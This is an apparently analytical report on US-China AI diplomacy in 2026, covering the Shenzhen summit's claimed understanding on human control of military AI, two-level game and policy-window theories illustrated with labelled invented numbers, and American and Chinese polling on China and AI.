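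Most of the speech was about the wider relationship. Bessent said the leaders had never met face to face so often in one year, and he described the boards of trade and investment they had created (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The same small group of officials was handling AI along with several other subjects.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and quoted a Chinese saying that the future is bright but the road is winding. Its summary of his remarks does not mention testing models or reporting incidents. EconoTimes likewise found that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list Bessent's specific topics. The agenda Bessent described was therefore an American one, and Beijing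 had not publicly accepted it when the leaders met nine days later.

The United States and China were at odds over AI in the days before the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Asked whether the declaration would affect the summit, she said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting.

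### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements.

He described the understanding in different ways in the same interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, but the later ones might not, because a commander could approve an operation and leave the individual targets to software. Nobody has said publicly what makes an operation "major", or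 whether a cyberattack could be one.

China has not publicly confirmed the understanding in these terms. Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither this account nor the longer Chinese version mentions military decisions. There appears to be no later Chinese statement confirming or denying what Bessent said.

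Xi's sentence is broad enough to include military decisions, so it is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is weak evidence for that account because the phrase is familiar in Chinese policy. China's Global AI Governance Initiative used it in October 2023, more than three years before Bessent had anything to announce from Shenzhen, and did not mention a deal with Washington. Yang and Wang name four of the Chinese officials who attended, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi and He Lifeng, and none of the four is from the armed forces.

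The Lima pledge, by contrast, appears in nearly identical texts from both governments. The Shenzhen understanding has no common text, which is more serious because it would cover far more kinds of decision. Xi's published words contain no instruction to a Chinese general, and an American official could not quote them to Beijing as a promise. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

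The leaders probably did discuss the subject. Autonomous weapons had come up in general terms in May, and human control was on the agenda Bessent set out before the trip. Xi may have agreed to a general statement that Bessent then described in more specific terms, or Beijing may have accepted the point in private but not wanted to publish a commitment that bound its military. The public accounts are consistent with either explanation.

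In the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump also named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area where the countries should cooperate more. Xi, not Trump, spoke about risk in this account, which reverses the two countries' roles at Geneva. Chinese officials chose what to include, so the contrast shows how Beijing wanted to appear and may not reflect the balance of the conversation.

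### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange under the AI Dialogue no later than November. As of 17 November, they had not announced a date. By early December, there was no public report that the exchange had taken place, and neither government had said that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the exchange.

On the available evidence, the dialogue has met once, in New York, before the leaders formally announced it. Officials may have met again without disclosing it. China's commerce ministry disclosed the New York dialogue four days after the talks began, and a working-level meeting could stay private for longer. But the ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had first met by video six days earlier, according to Ng. That board and the AI Dialogue came out of the same negotiations, so one might have expected similar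 publicity for an AI round.

### Why the window opened in 2026

Lee credits Mythos with at least part of the momentum on AI in the days before the May summit. A comparison with the Busan meeting of October 2025 supports that view. At Busan, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce and wanted to announce good news, but they did no more than mention AI. Seven months later, the truce was still in force and they still wanted good news, but Mythos had appeared in the meantime, and they agreed to open AI talks. The subjects under discussion, misuse by non-state actors and warnings about incidents, also fit Lee's view because they are natural topics to raise in response to a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

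The comparison is imperfect because the leaders had little time at Busan for anything but trade, while officials had much longer to prepare for Beijing. Mythos also doesn't explain why the incident channel came in September rather than May. By September there had been other alarms, including break-ins by AI agents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, and their influence is hard to separate from that of Mythos.

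The trade truce probably made the talks possible. It brought the leaders back into regular contact, and the officials who negotiated it also ran the first AI dialogue. In September the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 at the same summit where they announced the AI agreements. Yet the truce had existed for half a year before AI talks made any progress, and that progress did not simply follow progress on trade. In May the leaders agreed to an AI dialogue even though Triolo judged that they had failed to reaffirm the truce, and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, would say only "We'll see about that" when asked about extending it.

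Both leaders also wanted something to show for their meetings. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that the two sides might choose something relatively easy to produce results, and that a deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. But Chen was talking about farm trade, and he named AI and chip controls as the contentious subjects. A dialogue, or a channel whose rules can be settled later, is much easier to agree on than a chip deal. The wish for results therefore helps explain why the AI outcomes were so modest and why they came at summits.

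It explains the Shenzhen meeting best. Bessent had no specific trade results to report, and the tariff cuts and the future of the truce had to wait for the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An understanding about military AI gave him an achievement to describe on television the next day. That is a reason to be careful with his account until a text appears, though it doesn't mean he invented the understanding.

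The evidence suggests that the truce brought the leaders together and the summits gave their officials deadlines. Mythos probably did the most to change Beijing's interest in the subject, because it gave China a danger of its own to worry about. Its effect on Trump is less clear. He accepted a dialogue and a channel, neither of which required him to slow down an American company, in the same month that he dismissed the larger fears about AI.

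## Why can a deal become impossible when neither side's view of the risk has changed?

Donald Trump made an AI deal in September 2026 without believing in the larger dangers of AI, and a president who does believe in them may still be unable to make one. Political scientists explain this by looking at what each leader has to negotiate at home.

### Bargaining at two tables

The best-known account is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the American political scientist Robert Putnam. Putnam pictures a leader negotiating at two tables. The foreign counterpart sits at one, and at the other sit legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups, who can punish the leader for a bad deal or refuse to carry it out. Putnam calls this a two-level game, in which a sensible move at one table may be disastrous at the other.

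A deal therefore needs ratification in both countries, meaning any domestic approval it needs to take effect and last. This can be a Senate vote or something much less formal, such as public approval ratings, which Heldt and Mello count as a form of ratification in *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic either. When Japan considered a naval arms treaty in 1930, its military had a special say in whether to approve it.

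A government's win-set is the set of agreements that its domestic supporters and veto holders would accept. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Both countries must also approve the same text, so if one legislature amends it, the negotiators have to go back to the other government.

The people who approve a deal compare it with having no deal. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe without an agreement will accept worse terms, so beliefs about the risk affect the size of a win-set. But the size also depends on who takes part in the decision, what procedure they follow and how popular the leader is. Any of these can change without anyone learning anything new about AI.

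### An example with invented numbers

In this example, every possible AI agreement falls on a line from 0 to 100. A deal at 0 is entirely on American terms, so China lets outsiders test its frontier models and the United States keeps all its chip controls. A deal at 100 is entirely on Chinese terms, so the United States drops the controls and China promises only to keep talking. These terms and all the numbers are invented.

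Suppose Washington can accept anything up to 55 and Beijing anything from 45 up, so deals between 45 and 55 are possible. Then the FBI arrests a congressional aide on charges of spying for China. The case has nothing to do with AI, but members of Congress who had ignored the negotiations start asking why the president is making concessions to Beijing. The most that Washington can accept falls to 40, which is below Beijing's minimum, so no deal is possible.

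| Invented situation | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 0 to 55 | 45 to 100 | 45 to 55 |
| After a mild scandal | 0 to 50 | 45 to 100 | 45 to 50 |
| After a serious scandal | 0 to 40 | 45 to 100 | None |

The serious scandal makes every deal impossible, although neither government thinks AI is more or less dangerous than before. Beijing could save the agreement by accepting 40, but Xi Jinping would have to explain to his officials why China was making concessions because of an American spy case.

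Putnam argues that publicity can make a deal impossible by bringing new people into the decision, often people who are less worried about having no agreement. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favored trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed once they became public. A change of procedure can have the same effect. If all 100 senators vote, a deal with 55 supporters would pass under majority rule but fail as a treaty, which needs two-thirds.

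### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

Something similar happened to SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. At the end of August, while the Senate was considering it, Senator Frank Church revealed that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was facing a hard re-election campaign and worried about appearing soft on the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. He said there was "no likelihood" that the Senate would ratify the treaty while the troops remained, as quoted in Time's *The Storm over Cuba*. The committee interrupted its treaty hearings for a month to hold hearings on the brigade.

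In a speech published by the American Presidency Project, Carter said the brigade had probably been in Cuba since the mid-1970s, and possibly longer. The Wilson Center describes it as left over from the aftermath of the 1962 missile crisis. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* argues that its discovery would probably not have caused such a furor a year or two earlier, when the 1980 presidential campaign was further away.

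The brigade was only one reason SALT II failed. The treaty already had fierce critics, who called it a sellout, according to *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty*. The news about the brigade was old and concerned ground troops, but it delayed the Senate's work on a nuclear treaty until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter withdrew the treaty the following month. The brigade may also have led some senators to trust Soviet promises less, even if it did not change their views of nuclear weapons. The two governments still agreed to respect the treaty's limits during the 1980s, which did not require the Senate's consent.

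### Why a weak position at home can help

The mild scandal in the invented example would help American negotiators. It rules out the deals between 50 and 55, which Beijing would like best, and leaves those closer to American terms. Negotiators often use this advantage. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

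Because the tactic works, negotiators have a reason to exaggerate. If the Americans could accept 55 but insist that Congress will allow only 43, the Chinese may believe them and walk away from a deal that both sides could have approved. The Chinese may also dismiss a true warning as exaggeration.

Putnam thought this tactic was harder for diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship, because foreigners assume the leader can overrule objections. By that reasoning, Xi can accept a wider range of deals than an American president but has less bargaining power. This holds only if Xi is as free of domestic constraints as foreigners assume.

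A small win-set also makes the other government doubt that a promise will last. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. Deliberate cheating is a different difficulty, known as the commitment problem, but the two can be hard to tell apart from abroad.

### When a leader will sign

A leader can also refuse a deal that both countries would ratify. Putnam estimates that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. President Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

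A simple condition for one leader is to sign when

**security gain + domestic effect > 0**

The security gain is how much safer the leader thinks the country would be with the deal than without it. The domestic effect is the leader's political gains at home minus the political losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the security gain is 3 and the domestic effect is −2, so the total is 1 and the leader signs. If a scandal pushes the domestic effect down to −5, the total becomes −2 and the leader rejects the same deal, even though the security gain is still 3. The domestic effect also varies between leaders, and a hawkish reputation may make it less damaging.

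A leader who expects no security gain from a deal may still sign it if a successful summit brings some political credit at home. That could describe Trump in September 2026, though nobody outside his circle knows how he weighed security against political credit.

The formula treats safety and politics as interchangeable, but Putnam expects leaders to put domestic politics first when they have to choose, partly because their jobs depend on it. He also describes leaders who use a foreign deal to do something they already wanted to do. At a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a government stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. He seemed reluctant in public but privately favored the policy, and would have struggled to pass it without foreign pressure. Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices, as some of his own economic officials wanted.

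Disagreement within each government made the Bonn deal easier, because some officials in each country supported what foreign governments were demanding. American disagreement over China is usually less helpful. Hardly any opponent of an AI deal would complain that it asked too much of Beijing, so their objections mostly narrow the range of deals Washington can accept. There could be exceptions, such as the American AI executives who called for stricter regulation in September 2026 and might welcome foreign support for it.

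### Why both leaders are rarely ready together

Suppose each leader's condition for a deal holds in 30 percent of months. If the two conditions are independent, both hold in only 9 percent of months (0.3 × 0.3), so both leaders would be willing at the same time in about one month in eleven.

Events that affect both countries can make their leaders more likely to be willing to make a deal at the same time. For example, a summit or an alarming accident might affect both governments in a quarter of all months, with each leader willing 75 percent of the time in those months and 15 percent of the time in the others. Each would still be willing 30 percent of the time overall, but both would be willing at once about 16 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if their willingness were unrelated. Nearly all of those occasions would fall in the months with a summit or an accident. An event that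 pleases one government and angers the other has the opposite effect and can push the figure below 9 percent.

The record since 2024 somewhat fits this pattern. Washington was more interested than Beijing in late 2024, but Beijing was more interested a year later, at Busan. They agreed to talk only in 2026, when both governments had a series of summits and became alarmed about Claude Mythos within a few months. Three episodes are too few to establish a probability, but they show that one government can be interested while the other is not.

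### Kingdon's policy windows

Two leaders who want a deal also need a workable proposal to sign. John Kingdon, another American political scientist, argued in 1984 that a major policy change is possible only when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the people in power are willing and able to adopt it. He called the short period when all three conditions hold a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis write in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that many such windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

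Often no proposal is ready, because attention can shift in a day while a good proposal may take years. Specialists circulate drafts, hear objections and cut costs until officials find the idea acceptable. They usually have to do this before the crisis, then wait for a problem they can present their idea as a solution to. A crisis may not hold attention for long unless it confirms an existing worry. Kingdon found that officials may also be slow to take up a problem until they know a solution exists.

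The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* notes that some policy windows open on schedule and others unexpectedly. They can close when a crisis passes, an important official leaves or no single proposal wins out.

Kingdon was describing decisions within one government, but a deal between the United States and China needs favorable politics in both capitals and a proposal that suits both. Such a proposal was ready for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In 2026 Mythos supplied the problem and the summits helped with the politics, but the available proposals had little substance, and the incident channel had no agreed list of what to report.

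Such a list is hard to prepare without the right institutions. Asia Society argues that when agencies cannot evaluate models or define thresholds, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". It names nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of talks with China about AI risks. An executive order in June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but companies don't have to take part. China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. The next window for a deal could therefore close with little more ready for the leaders to sign.

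### The limits of these theories

Win-sets are hard to measure before a deal succeeds or fails. Even at Bonn, where the governments were allies, negotiators usually misjudged one another's domestic politics, and most American officials missed Schmidt's strategy. China's domestic politics are much harder to judge. Asia Society lists eight Chinese ministries and other official bodies with a stake in AI talks, including the security ministries and the armed forces, as well as newer technical networks. Outsiders cannot say which of them could stop a deal, or on what terms. Any real equivalents of Beijing's 45 and Washington's 55 would therefore be guesses. A single line is also too simple for talks that cover several subjects, where a concession on trade might win approval for a provision on AI.

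Analysts can also fit the theory to any outcome afterward, by concluding that the win-sets overlapped if the governments reached a deal and did not overlap if the talks failed. That reasoning is circular unless there is separate evidence of what each side would have accepted.

Kingdon's account has the same weakness. He studied health and transport policy in the United States. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, find that his ideas are flexible enough to fit almost any case, which helps explain why many later studies use them superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 studies from 2014 to 2022 that applied his framework. About two thirds concerned health, governance or the environment, so foreign policy has had much less attention. Blavoukos, in *The multiple streams approach in foreign policy*,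 applies it to major foreign policy shifts, including the first substantial Israeli-Palestinian agreement. But studying only cases where policy changed cannot show how often the same conditions occurred without a change.

A fairer test would identify the people who can block a deal, and what they would refuse, before the outcome is known. The SALT II case comes closer than most, because Church said publicly, months before Carter withdrew the treaty, what the Senate would not accept. A senator's threat to cut off funding for the incident channel could provide similar evidence about an AI deal. A test of which deals could win domestic approval in Beijing would have to rely on much weaker evidence.

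## Do voters punish leaders who deal with a rival?

Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist, went to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a hawk, a leader who favors pressure and confrontation, can make peace with less political damage at home than a dove, who favors compromise. If that holds for AI, the same agreement with Beijing would hurt a dovish president more than a hawkish one.

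### What voters learn from a hawk's signature

Voters cannot easily judge whether a deal with a rival is safe. A president has intelligence reports and expert advice that voters lack, but may also be too fond of making deals. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models voters who learn something from whether a policy fits the politician proposing it. In the model, under some conditions, a governing party's electoral prospects improve as its policy becomes less typical of the party.

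Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks a deal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A hawk would sign 60 percent of safe deals and 10 percent of unsafe ones, while a dove would sign 90 percent of safe deals and 70 percent of unsafe ones. If the hawk signs, the voter should think the deal is about 86 percent likely to be safe (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If the dove signs, the figure is only 56 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.6), because doves sign most unsafe deals too.

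The hawk in this example also turns down 40 percent of the safe deals. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China* (Cukierman and Tommasi 1997), which makes an earlier version of the argument, concludes that such reversals are rare because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances. So hawks may be able to make peace without much punishment from voters, but they seldom want to. A hawk's support for a deal is also a weaker signal when voters are unsure how hawkish the leader was.

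Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about information from disputes about values. If a hawkish leader signed an AI agreement with China, that might reassure voters who doubt China would keep its promises, but it would do little for those who think it wrong to bargain with a communist government at all.

### An experiment about China and the Arctic

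Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They describe the main one in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly made the president a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. In half the stories, the president withdrew American troops and canceled military exercises, and in the other half he kept the existing policy.

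The withdrawal raised disapproval by about 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost much more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval overall, but respondents still penalized the dove. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's withdrawal served the national interest, and more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

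The foreign leader's reputation also affects public support. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks surveyed another 1,455 people and found more disapproval of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because respondents doubted that the other country would keep its side of the bargain. In two experiments in 2021, Americans read about a Russian leader who closed a military base in the Arctic. When the United States was the stronger power in the region, support for closing American bases in return was 16 points higher if the Russian leader was a dove than if he was a hawk. When Russia was stronger, the leader's reputation made almost no difference.

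None of these experiments concerned AI, so they are better evidence that reputation matters than of how much it would matter for an AI deal. Withdrawing troops is a one-sided concession that voters can easily picture, while an AI agreement would probably bind both countries and involve technical rules that few voters would read. The penalty for an AI deal could therefore be much smaller than 35 points, or close to zero for something as mild as the AI Dialogue.

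### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can make these deals too, at a higher price. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and four arms control agreements, and it concerns senators more than voters. In the model, a person judges military spending by

**U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)**

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the same share for the rival. The first part is what remains to use at home, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over. The weight *g* is how much the person cares about that competition, so hawks have a high *g*.

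Suppose both countries spend a quarter of their resources on the military. Someone with a *g* of 1 is content with that level, but someone with a *g* of 0.5 would rather spend about a tenth, even if the rival cuts nothing. A dovish president might therefore sign a treaty while expecting the other side to cheat. Most senators don't know what the president knows, so they look to a hawkish colleague who specializes in defense. That senator can ask for something in return for an endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

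| Agreement | President | Price at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Submarine and bomber programs he already wanted | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Offer of higher defense spending | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Little | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | A major nuclear modernization program | Approved 71–26 |

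Kreps and colleagues think Jimmy Carter came close to winning over Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democratic senator, before the crises of late 1979 made the concessions needed for Nunn's support too great.

The pattern fits their theory, but we cannot tell from four cases whether hawkishness or party loyalty explains it. Every Democrat who voted on George W. Bush's treaty supported it, while only 32 percent of Republicans supported Barack Obama's. Republican senators may have distrusted Obama's judgment on arms control, or they may have wanted to deny him a success. Either motive would give a Democratic president more trouble, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the two produce the same behavior in their model.

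The same suspicion could arise over AI. A president who already wanted to regulate American AI companies would have a reason to sign an agreement requiring it, whether or not China complied, and critics would probably say so. A president known for opposing such rules would be harder to accuse of using China as an excuse.

### What Americans think of China

American opinion of China is still mostly negative but has improved since 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026), 27 percent of Americans had a favorable view of China in March 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) also asks whether China is, on balance, a partner, competitor or enemy of the United States. The share choosing "enemy" fell from 42 percent in spring 2024 to 33 percent a year later and 28 percent in January 2026. In the January 2026 survey, 60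 percent chose "competitor" and 10 percent chose "partner".

Age divides Republicans on this question almost as much as party divides the country. In the January survey, Pew Research Center found that 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of younger Republicans. Among Democrats the figures were 18 and 10 percent. (Both groups include people who only lean toward the party.)

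The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, asks about policy. It gives people a choice between "friendly cooperation and engagement with China" and actively limiting the growth of China's power. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports the results from July 2026:

| Group | Majority view | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | Cooperation | 57% |
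| Liberal Democrats | Cooperation | 72% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | Cooperation | 64% |
| Republicans outside the MAGA movement | Cooperation | 57% |
| MAGA Republicans | Limiting China | 63% |

In the survey, 61 percent of Republicans said they support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, so the result is less reassuring for a Republican president than the national majority suggests.

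Americans can favor a specific bargain with a country they distrust. *As Trump goes to China* (Montanaro, NPR, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but wanted to keep a strong trading relationship. *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports that majorities favored lower tariffs in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of farm goods. An incident channel, though, doesn't benefit households as obviously as cheaper goods do.

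After the September summit, the Chicago Council and Brookings surveyed 1,022 adults between 25 September and 5 October (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Survey of American Public Opinion on China*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that both parties' supporters wanted to avoid war, but Democrats favored cooperation and Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage. The new AI talks had not obviously made China popular by late November, just after the Shenzhen meeting. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 28 percent considered China an enemy, 32 percent considered it unfriendly, and only 21 percent called it friendly or an ally.

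### What Americans think of AI

Concern about AI is more common than support for a hard line on China. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 51 percent of Americans in the July survey considered AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years. About 52 percent said there was not enough regulation of advanced technologies like AI, and 15 percent said there was too much. Those who said there was not enough made up 60 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of MAGA Republicans.

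Opinion of AI is also becoming more negative. The share of respondents who thought its risks outweighed its benefits rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, although another 40 percent said they didn't know enough to judge.

People who want more regulation at home don't necessarily want to negotiate it with China. Some may conclude that the United States has to stay ahead. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to lead in AI. American Compass, a conservative advocacy group, found widespread opposition to companies exporting advanced AI chips to China. Its polling warrants some caution because of its position on trade, but the finding suggests that an AI agreement would be harder to defend if it came with chip sales.

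A general question about cooperation also doesn't measure support for a joint AI agreement. Someone who favors "friendly cooperation" may be thinking of trade or student visas, and could still object to Chinese officials inspecting an American data center. A useful poll would describe the terms, including what each country gives up and how it would check on the other, and then ask about the same terms with an opponent's criticism included.

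### What people tell pollsters and what changes their votes

Most voters pay little attention to agreements of this kind. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found majority support for the treaty. But 52 percent of Americans had heard only a little about it, and 31 percent had heard nothing and so could hardly punish or reward the president for it.

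An experiment removes this difficulty by having people read about the policy and then say whether they approve of a hypothetical president. Their answers help show what they think of the policy, but exaggerate how much it would affect their votes in an election, where they also consider prices, immigration and party loyalty.

Majority support for cooperation doesn't guarantee that a politician gains by offering it, either. *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (2022), a study of American election surveys, finds that hawkish candidates have an advantage at the ballot box even after accounting for how closely voters agree with them on policy. This is because voters associate hawkishness with strong leadership, though not with decency or compassion. So a candidate who attacks an AI deal as weak might gain support from people who would tell a pollster they like the deal.

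Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 45 percent of Americans described themselves as people who believe military force should be used rarely, but only 38 percent did so when the question used the word "dove". Voters could likewise respond differently to an AI agreement if one side in an election called it a safety hotline and the other called it a concession to Beijing.

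Low public attention gives a president room to act, at least until an opponent or a scandal makes the agreement famous.

### What Chinese surveys can show

Chinese respondents also seem open to talking. In separate polls by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and its partners, 61 percent of Chinese and 60 percent of Americans favored cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary, according to the Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. The question lets people choose both policies at once, which may be why the two results are so close.

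*Threat and Opportunity* (2026), based mainly on a survey from October 2025 to January 2026, found that the Chinese public supports engaging Washington directly on the issues that strain the relationship most. Cultural exchange and education, which diplomats usually treat as safer subjects, ranked lower. But a plurality would support restricting Americans in China if the United States restricted Chinese people. The Chinese government could therefore find public support for either negotiation or retaliation.

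Censorship limits what researchers can learn from surveys in China. State media influence what people know about the United States, and some respondents may give the answer they think is safe. Many surveys with foreign partners also need official approval, which discourages researchers from asking the most sensitive questions. If support for talks rose after a summit, outsiders could not easily tell whether people had changed their minds or had only noticed a change in the official line.

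Even if respondents answered honestly, a survey would be a weaker guide to the political risk Xi Jinping faces at home than to the risk an American president faces, because Chinese voters cannot remove Xi. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that this reverses the Nixon logic and makes a dove the more likely peacemaker. An autocrat doesn't need a hawk's credibility with the public, the officials who can restrain him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, and a dove wants an agreement more. Goldfien's two cases each pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Sadat kept pursuing a deal even after several of his foreign ministers resigned.

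Goldfien chose these cases partly because they were already well known, and both ended in success, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it does. Xi doesn't obviously resemble Gorbachev or Sadat, who made large concessions early to get a deal.

### Does Trump have a hawk's advantage?

Trump fits the Nixon story in some ways. He fought a tariff war with China and has resisted rules for AI companies, so nobody could easily portray him as eager to regulate AI or to please Beijing. But his reputation is mixed. Mattes and Weeks noted in 2020 that he had campaigned on ending America's wars but often acted as a hawk in office.

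The polls don't show that Trump has persuaded his own supporters to favor cooperation with China. Kafura found that the public's shift toward cooperation matched Trump's general direction after the Beijing summit, but most MAGA Republicans still preferred to limit China's power two months later. Trump's summits also can't explain all of the improvement in opinion, because the share of Americans calling China an enemy had fallen by nine percentage points before he met Xi in Busan. Between 2024 and 2026, warmth toward China rose by 16 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans on the Chicago Council's 100-point scale. Some Democrats may have been reacting against Trump's tariffs.

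A different explanation is that Trump's supporters dislike the policy but stay with him anyway. Alexander Haig, Nixon's deputy national security adviser, expected the same in 1972. During the Moscow summit, he warned that right-wing Republicans would make trouble over SALT I, but added that "in a pragmatic sense, they have nowhere else to go". If this is why Trump loses little support, the reason is his hold over the party and not what people infer about the deal from his signing it. The Constitution also bars him from another term, so voters could punish only other Republicans at the polls.

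The AI agreements of September 2026 are a poor test in any case, because they require so little that either kind of president could sign them. If the hawk in the earlier example would accept 90 percent of safe dialogues and 80 percent of unsafe ones, his signature would raise a voter's confidence that a dialogue is safe only from 50 to 53 percent. A major concession from Trump, such as a limit on what American companies may build, would be a proper test.

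A Democratic successor would probably have to concede more at home to get the same agreement. Carter and Obama tried to win support for their arms treaties by offering more defense spending, and Moscow does not seem to have objected. For AI, the obvious concession to hawks in Congress would be tighter chip controls, which Beijing has complained about since the first talks. Offering them to win over a senator could lead China to reject the agreement. A Democrat would therefore have a strong reason to use executive agreements, which don't need Senate approval.

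A hawkish Republican successor would have more credibility but might be slower to sign a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters take this into account, a hawk may reject a mutually beneficial deal before the election.

Trump's successor, from either party, would inherit whatever he had agreed to by then, but that might not be enough to protect them politically. Carter inherited a nearly finished SALT II agreement from two Republican presidents, but he set it aside and sought deeper cuts, which helped confirm his reputation as a dove. A Democrat who kept the terms Trump had accepted could at least point out that a Republican president had agreed to them.

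## How do Congress, elections and companies change the cost in Washington?

Most American voters pay little attention to talks with Beijing, but members of Congress and AI companies follow them closely. They can turn an obscure agreement into a public argument or help a president defend it. In September 2026, as Xi Jinping prepared to visit Washington, lawmakers made conflicting demands of Donald Trump within a single week.

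### The week before the September summit

On 18 September 2026, 29 House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four goals: shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent channel for crises and reports of anomalous events, steps against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese AI researchers. They argued that a model trained in one country can do harm in another, yet the two countries with the most capable AI had "no reliable means to inform one another" of the risks.

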